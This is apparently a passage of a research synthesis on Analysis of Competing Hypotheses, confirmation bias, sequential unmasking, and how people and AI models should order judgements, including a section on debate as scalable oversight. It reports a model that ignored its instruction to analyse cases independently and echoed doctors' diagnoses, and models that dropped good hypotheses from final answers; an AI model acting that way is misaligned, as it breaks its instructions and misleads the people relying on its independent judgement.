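People mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. But they gave more weight to evidence that supported what they already believed. Cheikes and colleagues measured this as the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation and how strongly they thought the next batch of evidence supported it.

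| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 12 with experience as intelligence analysts | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 12 without such experience | 0.19 | 0.77 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. It came from comparing seven people with five, and the researchers had not recruited participants with this comparison in mind. The test also treated nine results from each person as if they came from nine different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. On this evidence, ACH might reduce bias in beginners, but there's no sign that it helps the professionals it was designed for.

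ACH did seem to make people's misreadings more balanced. When people read meaning into evidence that the researchers considered irrelevant to an explanation, those without ACH saw it as support 78 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those using ACH. But this tendency to see support had little to do with which explanation people favoured, so it wasn't confirmation bias.

A 2008 article by Lehner and colleagues has the same title and mostly the same authors. Later researchers describe it as having 24 participants and the same pattern of results, so it probably reports the same experiment rather than a second confirmation.

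Other experiments have given ACH little support. Karvetski and Mandel report that Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. In another experiment they cite, mock analysts gave less coherent probabilities after using ACH than before, and were no more accurate than a control group.

Karvetski and Mandel's own experiment used evidence more like what analysts get. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether a gang member or a street artist was responsible for the graffiti in each of six cases. The evidence included words such as "likely" and claims from informants of varying reliability. It was too vague to give a correct probability to compare answers with, so the researchers tested whether people's judgements were consistent with one another and with their interpretation of the evidence. ACH gave no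 advantage on any of the tests. People using it also rated evidence that favoured neither explanation as if it favoured one.

The researchers supplied the evidence in these experiments, but Maegherman and colleagues (2020) let 191 law students choose what to find out about a suspect. Some students had learned ACH, while others had only been told about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could help clear the suspect, and they reached similar views on guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix. If students who have just been told about bias already look for counter-evidence, ACH has little left to improve. However, the students were doing an exercise set by researchers, whereas the analyst who wrote the county memo was short of time and had a finished draft.

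The matrix's layout may also matter. In a 2024 study of 161 staff and students at a British university, people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when each hypothesis had its own row. ACH's layout, with hypotheses across the top, worked no better than plain text. Rows may make it easier to read everything about one hypothesis before moving to the next.

### Averaging several people's judgements

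Mandel and colleagues reduced errors much more by adjusting the analysts' answers afterwards. They first made each person's four probabilities add up to 100 per cent. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 add up to 120, so each would lose 5 points. This correction reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, 61 per cent below the original. Averaging just three people's answers gave most of the benefit of averaging.

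The 61 per cent is less impressive when compared with simple baselines. Ignoring the evidence and giving each tribe 25 per cent would have produced an average error of about 0.13. Copying the tribes' population shares from the puzzle would have produced an error of about 0.10, almost as good as the corrected average of 50 professionals. Averaging random answers also reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers, because extreme guesses cancel out in both cases.

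But averaging the analysts' answers did improve the *ranking* of the tribes, which it couldn't have done if the answers were random. Together, the analysts evidently knew something that was hard to see in any one person's answer.

Averaging gets rid of mistakes that differ from person to person, not the ones people share. If everyone has the same bias *b*, and their individual errors are independent with variance *v*, the expected squared error of the average of *n* people is

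*b*² + *v*/*n*

Adding people reduces only the second term. If three colleagues all read "The programme cut admissions by 15 per cent" before estimating the effect of the visits, the sentence could raise all their estimates, and the average would still be too high. The 50 analysts had worked alone, without a draft answer.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of ACH can accept that its scoring is poor and still argue that a matrix is useful because it lists the alternatives and records the reasoning. The US handbook describes the method's main purpose in similar terms. Someone reviewing the county memo could dispute the −2 in the second row without redoing the whole analysis, and a colleague who took over the work could see which evidence the conclusion depended on.

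Some defenders make stronger claims. The Federation of American Scientists drew attention to a 2000 paper by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, who compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that ACH had a significant advantage. Cheikes and colleagues call Folker's results mixed because ACH helped analysts with one problem but not with another.

Another objection is that real intelligence work is much messier than a puzzle about tribes. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why ACH should help with messy problems if it doesn't help with neat ones. Their reply is reasonable for the scoring, but less so for the first step, listing the hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues gave their participants four hypotheses, Cheikes and colleagues gave theirs three, and Karvetski and Mandel gave theirs two, so nobody had to think of a missing one. In the county memo, the whole difficulty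 was thinking of the missing explanation. These experiments can't show whether an instruction to list every possible explanation would have led the analyst to the day clinics.

The data support rating each piece of evidence against every hypothesis, which made analysts much better at judging which evidence was useful, but they don't support adding up the negative ratings. It is plausible that reviewers catch more mistakes when they have a matrix to look at, but none of the experiments measured this.

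An analyst can keep the matrix but replace its scoring with a probability calculation. With the same illustrative probabilities as before, and all three explanations equally likely at the start, the county matrix gives about 93 per cent for the change in hospital practice, 5 per cent for the visits and 2 per cent for chance. These figures are too rough to trust to the nearest percentage point, but a councillor who initially thinks the visits are the most likely explanation can change the starting odds and see how much the results change.

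### Matrices filled in by models

Filling in a large matrix is tedious, and models can do it quickly. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts claims, evidence and objections from a set of documents. When a user wants to compare two claims, a model finds the relevant items, marks whether each one supports or opposes each claim, and presents them in a matrix based on ACH, starting with the items that best distinguish the claims. The user can overrule any rating or set an item aside to see what changes.

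In one demonstration, an analyst asks whether the United States could close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years. The matrix shows that most of the evidence, such as reliance on China and limited refining capacity, describes the present situation and fits either answer. An ordinary summary could easily have presented those facts as an argument that the gap will persist.

Another demonstration shows how a matrix can mislead. A researcher wants to know whether adding a redesigned cancer drug to an existing treatment improves patients' outcomes. The system finds 16 items of evidence in favour and 4 against. Twelve of the 16 come from studies in mice, while the items against include the conclusion of a large clinical trial in which the drug failed. Tumours responded in 27.7 per cent of trial patients who received the combination and 36.0 per cent of those who received the existing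 treatment alone. Counting the items would have led to the wrong conclusion. The researcher notices the problem by colouring the items by source.

Vink and colleagues tested the system with four professionals, giving each a guided demonstration of about an hour. All of them recognised the kind of reasoning it displayed, but they also judged evidence by things the matrix left out. For example, a lawyer explained that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs lower-court rulings. The researchers didn't compare the system with other tools or measure whether people reached better conclusions. The system works only with the documents that users give it, so it couldn't have found the day clinics unless someone had uploaded the hospital bulletin.

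Models, like the matrix, may be weak at weighing evidence. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) summarises a study that rated Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against the standards for American intelligence analysts. Analysis of alternatives was among the models' best areas, but they struggled to describe sources' credibility and to express uncertainty. A model might therefore be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for deciding how much each piece of evidence should count.

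In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment on whether structured techniques help models think of good hypotheses. They took 988 cases from sources such as research papers, accident investigations and accounts of computer failures, and removed the conclusions. They then asked 15 models to propose hypotheses from the remaining facts, with and without access to 12 techniques, including ACH. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers used the results to give each model a rating similar to those used in chess.

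Averaged over all 15 models, the techniques made almost no difference to ratings, though Kimi K2.5's rose by 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 58. In the published ratings, the techniques raised scores by an average of about 25 points in finance, computing and safety, where models could propose several hypotheses, and lowered them by about 25 in the three scientific subjects, where models had to settle on one.

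Zhong and colleagues found a possible reason in the models' working. Some models came up with several good hypotheses while using the techniques, then left most of them out of the final answer. An organisation that uses a model this way should probably ask for the full list of hypotheses as well as the one the model chose. The experiment didn't test ACH separately, and the ratings reflect how well the hypotheses fitted the facts and covered the possibilities, not whether they were true. Whether a model reaches more accurate conclusions by filling in an ACH matrix than by simply answering the question remains untested.

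### When the model that wrote the draft also fills in the matrix

If the analyst asked the model that drafted the memo to produce the whole matrix, it might list only "the visits" and "chance" as explanations and omit hospital practice because nothing in the draft suggested it. Even if the analyst then added every row of evidence, including the neighbouring counties, the same probabilities as before would make the visits about 72 per cent likely. Adding a column for hospital practice lowers that to 5 per cent. Probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so leaving out the true explanation makes the others look more likely than they are.

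In this case, ACH's own scoring would give a useful warning. Both remaining explanations score −3, so each has serious evidence against it, which suggests that something is missing. A column headed "another explanation" would remind the analyst of this, but the analyst would have to guess its ratings.

The model's choice of evidence matters just as much. If the matrix included only the original memo's evidence (the county's figures and the four favourable studies), the visits would score 0 and chance −1. The matrix would then support the draft's conclusion and look more rigorous than four references at the end of a sentence. A search shaped by the draft could easily produce such a matrix. In Xiao and Yu's tests, a wrong hint from the user was enough to keep counter-evidence out of many of the GPT-5.6 models' searches.

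Asking a model for more alternatives doesn't guarantee good ones. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that models generate many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. A matrix with eight hypotheses could still omit the right one, and weak rivals would make the draft's conclusion look stronger.

Assessing the original theory separately may not be enough to reduce its influence. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes AI agents that look for the causes of software faults in heavy vehicles. In 6 of 12 cases, a separate agent assessed the theory of the person who had reported the fault, and that theory reached the final top three every time. People who report faults are often right, so this isn't necessarily bias. In one of the cases, both experts highly rated a hypothesis that only the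 agent assessing the reporter's theory had proposed.

A model's starting view doesn't always bias its conclusions, either. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents analysed data on immigration and social policy. Prompting them to adopt an anti-immigration view changed the methods they chose, but not their overall estimates or final verdicts. Human researchers with strong views had produced biased estimates from the same data. But the agents were analysing a fixed dataset, which leaves less room for picking evidence to fit a view than a web search does.

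The safest approach is to have a colleague, or a model in a new conversation, choose the columns without seeing the draft. Someone could then search separately for evidence on each explanation, with similar effort and the same rules for what counts as evidence. The model that wrote the draft could still help copy passages into the rows, because a person can check those against the sources.

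## Should people judge first, and should the model recommend an answer?

The head of department could read the evidence table and write down a rough estimate of what the visits achieved before opening the memo. In the original case, the memo's conclusion came first. A more drastic change would be to have the model set out only the evidence for and against each explanation, without giving a conclusion. Forensic scientists have been working on the question of order since well before chatbots existed.

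### How forensic examiners judge before they see the context

In an early experiment, fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already compared, this time believing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that counted 29 studies showing the influence of confirmation bias in 14 forensic disciplines.

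Fingerprint examiners don't need to know about a suspect's confession, so a laboratory can withhold it. The suspect's print can also bias them, but they need it for the comparison. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Official investigators found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error, as what examiners saw in Mayfield's print had affected what they saw in the one from Spain. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that the FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect.

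A 2008 letter about DNA evidence, *Sequential Unmasking*, had proposed a procedure for this. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, tightened it into linear sequential unmasking. For a fingerprint, it works like this:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in those judgements.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
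4. The examiner can revise the first record, within limits, and must document each change.

The 2008 version let examiners make any number of changes as long as they documented them. Dror and colleagues object that documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggest capping the number of changes, or allowing examiners to add features but not delete them. Another option is to require a second, blind review only when an examiner wants to reverse a confident judgement.

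The head of department could adopt most of this. Writing a note such as "probably little or no effect, fairly sure" before reading the memo would take a minute. If the estimate moved to 15 per cent afterwards, a colleague could ask what in the memo had justified the change.

In a later version of the method, which covers expert judgement more generally, people start with whatever is most relevant, most objective and least biasing. They may disagree about what that is. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would work through a file on alleged child abuse. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would start with the recording, then read the transcript. Some considered the recording the most objective item in the file, while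 others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

### Does the order protect the final judgement?

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested the idea on 308 people, most of whom had no experience assessing offenders. Participants read about a fictional man convicted of rape and filled in a checklist that predicts reoffending from an offender's age and criminal record. The correct result put his risk below average. Some participants also read details that the checklist doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. Everyone then chose whether to put his risk at, above or below the checklist's result.

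| When people read the extra details | Share who departed from the checklist |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the checklist | 76% |
| After using the checklist | 72% |

Almost all the departures were upwards. The extra details had a clear effect, but reading them later hardly reduced the bias. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if the order made no difference as if it helped.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the full method would exclude irrelevant details, not just postpone them. The original researchers, Oberlader and Verschuere, replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that excluding details isn't realistic in their field, where experts have little guidance on what counts as relevant. German law, for example, requires a case-specific assessment of an offender's risk.

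The critics also objected that the researchers had told everyone the correct checklist score. Of the people who hadn't yet read the extra details, 79 per cent filled in the checklist correctly, compared with 68 per cent of those who had. The study wasn't set up to compare these rates, but they suggest that filling in the checklist first may have prevented some errors. Because everyone then learned the correct score, this advantage couldn't carry over to the final assessment. Participants also never wrote down their own view of the man's risk before reading the extra details, so the experiment left out an important part of the method.

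Still, this result is a reason not to rely on reading order alone. People who see a persuasive but uninformative item just before they decide may use it regardless of what they read first.

Another safeguard is an evidence line-up, in which a fingerprint examiner gets several prints instead of one suspect's, including some that investigators know don't match. In two experiments in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, line-ups consistently reduced the effect of suggestive context on fingerprint judgements. A department could similarly give a reviewer the evidence table and three possible conclusions, without revealing which one the draft contains. It is unknown whether this would work for written reports.

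### Should the person or the model go first?

A model's answer is also context, but unlike a rumour about a confession, it is often right. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is an influential early study of "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that push people to think before they accept an AI system's suggestion, such as having them decide before they see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the suggestions. But there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it, and the designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

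Later results are more mixed. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found cognitive forcing could make automation bias worse. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which researchers gave people only part of an explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. This reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more.

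Judging first can also make people reject good advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies in which people accepted the AI's recommendation less often when it was delayed, whether it was right or wrong. The same trade-off arises when people check a finished answer. On two-option questions, with a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, judging first improves accuracy only if the extra share of wrong answers it leads people to reject is more than nine times the extra share of right ones.

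The best direct comparison so far comes from medicine. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. The doctors either saw the model's analysis before giving their own, or answered first using ordinary resources such as Google, pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and then revised them.

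Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85 per cent on average, and those who answered first scored 82. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the analysis first did about 9 per cent better (*p* = 0.026). They also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds against 688.

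This is evidence against a rule that people should always judge first, but it comes from cases where the model was very good. Working alone, the model scored 87 per cent, while the doctors' unaided first answers scored 75 per cent. People gain a lot by deferring to an adviser who is much better than they are. Everett and colleagues don't report separately how each group did when the model was wrong, which is where one would expect judging first to help.

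The doctors who answered first were still willing to revise their answers. After seeing the model's analysis, they improved their scores for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. Even the 14 doctors who asked the model no further questions each changed something.

### When the model copies the person

Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of 29 cases from the group of doctors who answered first, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time. When the model hadn't seen any doctor's answers, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses only 3 per cent of the time.

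For doctors who answered first, the model's second opinion partly repeated their own, so the trial didn't really compare two orders of independent judgement. This may also explain some of those doctors' lower scores. A simple fix would be for doctors to keep their first answer on paper and paste only the case into the model.

When a person and a model judge independently, their agreement or disagreement helps show how reliable an answer is. Suppose the person is right 75 per cent of the time on two-option questions, the model is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 67.5 per cent of questions and be right on 94 per cent of those (0.6375/0.675). When they disagree, the model will be right only 65 per cent of the time. If the person had adopted the model's answers instead, every answer would look equally reliable, at 85 per cent.

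In this example, judging first shows people which questions to investigate, namely the third on which they disagree with the model. This doesn't improve accuracy by itself, because the best policy without further checking is still to follow the model every time. But if a closer look settles 80 per cent of the disagreements correctly, overall accuracy rises from 85 to about 90 per cent. People who answer first and then quickly pick one of the two answers miss most of this benefit.

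### People defend their first answers

A recorded judgement can itself anchor later thinking. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one. Those who leaned towards innocence at first tended to acquit, and those who leaned towards guilt were more likely to convict. Some of them would probably have held the same view without writing it down. But in the dot experiment by Kaanders and colleagues, people also spent longer looking at the option they had already chosen.

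Time pressure seems to strengthen whichever answer comes first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe one experiment in which people saw an AI prediction at the start and moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. In another, people decided before seeing the AI's recommendation and were more willing to abandon their own choice when they had more time. In a third, people under time pressure who saw the recommendation first answered faster than those who saw it afterwards, and about as accurately.

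Judging first therefore works poorly for rushed work, unless the person has time to reconsider. The person also needs balanced evidence to judge from. If the head of department's table were one-sided, even a careful first estimate would probably match the memo, making the head more confident in the mistake.

Users may also refuse to judge first. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects people to abandon everyday tools that demand extra thought, though doctors and lawyers may be more willing to tolerate them.

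### Evaluative AI

The computer scientist Tim Miller argued in 2023 that the usual design is fundamentally flawed. The system recommends one answer and then explains why it is correct, which Miller calls "recommend and defend". People often ignore the explanation and just accept or dismiss the answer. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending one, and the person decides which to explore.

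In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) recount Miller's example of a doctor examining a suspicious patch of skin. An AI system rules out unlikely conditions and leaves a few plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. For each, it shows which features of the patch support the diagnosis and which count against it. Miller accepts that this takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and he proposes it for decisions that are important and fairly rare.

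The output resembles a matrix from Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, although a system can attach numbers to the evidence in a more principled way. For example, it can use the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The weight is positive for evidence in favour and negative for evidence against. If the items are independent, their weights can be added. In the earlier example of twenty documents, each supporting document would have a weight of about 0.48 and each of the others about −0.30, using logarithms to base 10.

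Yin, Miller and colleagues want systems to go further and rank the hypotheses (*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, 2026). In their example, a patient has a fever and a cough, and the system gives antiviral drugs and antibiotics a strength of 0.40 each and an asthma-type treatment 0.31. They stress that the ranking isn't a decision and that users should be able to challenge any part of it. Still, when one option clearly ranks first, a busy reader might treat the ranking as a recommendation.

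Yin and colleagues also propose that adding evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank. That is sensible if the evidence is a fair sample, but a one-sided search could raise a hypothesis's rank and still provide little information about whether it is true.

Sporsem and colleagues followed a related system for 18 months at a Norwegian hospital. It estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. For ethical reasons, clinicians saw the estimate only after they had decided on further treatment. They came to trust the system once they could compare its predictions with their own assessments, and they found a simple graph more useful than technical explanations. The study included only nine infants and three clinicians, and it didn't measure accuracy or what happens when clinicians see no prediction.

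### Can equal accuracy hide a change in errors?

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared the two approaches in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present among them. The AI assistance came from GPT-4 and was right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers randomly assigned people to five conditions:

- no AI
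- a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives
- evidence to explore, with no recommendation

They measured two things that a simple accuracy score mixes together. Sensitivity (*d*′) is how well someone can tell cases where the theme is present from cases where it isn't. The decision criterion (*c*) is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes. If *H* is the share of real themes that someone accepts and *F* is the share of false ones, then

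*d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [ Z(*H*) + Z(*F*) ]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. A higher *c* means the person demands more evidence.

Suppose two reviewers each judge 200 claims, of which 100 are true.

| | Cautious reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 60 | 77 |
| False claims accepted | 23 | 40 |
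| Correct decisions out of 200 | 137 | 137 |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1 | 1 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The reviewers are equally accurate and equally able to tell true claims from false ones, but the lenient reviewer lets through 17 more false claims. That difference matters a good deal to a department that worries about publishing memos like the one on home visits.

Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy or sensitivity between the five conditions. But compared with people who had no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower for people given a recommendation, 0.34 lower for those given a recommendation and explanation, and 0.21 lower for those given a recommendation and tools. It was 0.09 lower for people who explored evidence without a recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but knowledge had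 no effect on the criterion.

Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations create a "hidden bias" and that leaving them out preserves people's standards. The first claim is better supported than the second. The shift without a recommendation was 0.09, about half the shift with a plain recommendation, and failing to detect a shift doesn't show that there was none.

It's also unclear whether the shift was harmful. The baseline criterion in their analysis was a very cautious 1.16. With a sensitivity of 1, someone at that level would accept only about 25 of 100 real themes and 5 of 100 false ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise those figures to about 37 and 9, and correct decisions would increase from 120 to 128 out of 200. Here the shift would have moved people towards a more balanced standard, though a lower standard of evidence is a problem if false accusations are the main worry,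 as in the forensic example Benk and Miller use.

People took 48.5 seconds per decision on average when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when they were given a plain recommendation. They were not measurably more accurate on this task despite the extra time.

### Recommendations in an emergency

Mastrianni and colleagues tested whether an AI display should include a recommendation when doctors have very little time. Thirty-five clinicians listened to descriptions of injured children and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked without AI, with a display that summarised the patient's information, or with a similar display that ended with a recommendation. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

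The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as without AI, and 1.26 times as high with the summary alone, though the smaller increase could be chance. The direct comparison between the two displays was inconclusive (*p* = 0.15), so these results don't establish that adding the recommendation improved decisions.

Another reason for doubt is that accuracy differed between the conditions even among the many clinicians who settled on an answer before the recommendation appeared. Their early answers were right 64 per cent of the time in the condition with recommendations, compared with 55 per cent in the condition with only a summary. A recommendation they hadn't yet seen can't have caused this gap. Some of it may arise because clinicians who later corrected a mistake no longer counted as early deciders, and some may be luck.

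After judging first, the clinicians usually kept their answer when the recommendation contradicted it, which helped when the recommendation was wrong and hurt when it was correct. They kept a correct answer after a wrong recommendation in 29 cases and switched in 2, and they kept a wrong answer after a correct recommendation in 51 cases and switched in 15.

Withholding the model's answer may help people learn in the longer term. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned more from AI explanations without recommendations than they did with no AI. When they made their own decision first and then saw a recommendation, they learned no more than with no AI. An organisation that wants its analysts to get better at judging evidence might therefore accept slower work.

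### Two models arguing

A system can also give people an argument for each answer. In debate, two models defend opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. In consultancy, one model argues for a single answer and the judge can question the model. The analyst with the draft memo was in a situation similar to consultancy.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about stories that only the debating models could read. After a debate, people answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly and judge models 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent without help. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, presumably because the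 truth is easier to defend when an opponent can point out mistakes.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to subjects such as mathematics and coding, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. But it clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks the results were mixed.

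The comparison with consultancy can overstate debate's advantage, because in the main tests the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose judges accept 90 per cent of a consultant's right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. If the consultant is right half the time, judges will be right 75 per cent of the time. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, they will be right 88.5 per cent of the time. A debate format with 85 per cent accuracy would do better than the first consultant but worse than the second. However, when Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend, judges were still convinced of a wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

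Reading both sides isn't always enough. In the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who first read an argument for each option deferred less to the model but weren't clearly more accurate. In a debate about the county memo, neither side could quote the neighbouring counties' figures unless someone had obtained them.

### Devil's advocates and real dissent

An easier option is to assign a person or a model to attack the draft. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared assigned devil's advocates with a group member who really disagreed. The real dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of three versions of the assigned role. People may discount an objection when they know the speaker was told to make it. The experiment measured the ideas people produced, not whether their decisions were correct, so it can't show that assigned critics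 are useless.

A model told to criticise the memo is an assigned devil's advocate, and the head of department knows it would have objected to a sound memo too. The fact that it objected is therefore no evidence that the memo is flawed, though a specific objection might still be worth checking. In Xiao and Yu's tests, models often did much better when told to search for evidence against their hypothesis, but that instruction required them to look for documents, whereas a model told to criticise can comply by writing a few sceptical paragraphs.

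A model that answers the councillor's question in a new conversation, without seeing the memo, is closer to a real dissenter because it could have agreed with the memo. If its answer differs, the head of department can ask the analyst and the model which piece of evidence they disagree about.
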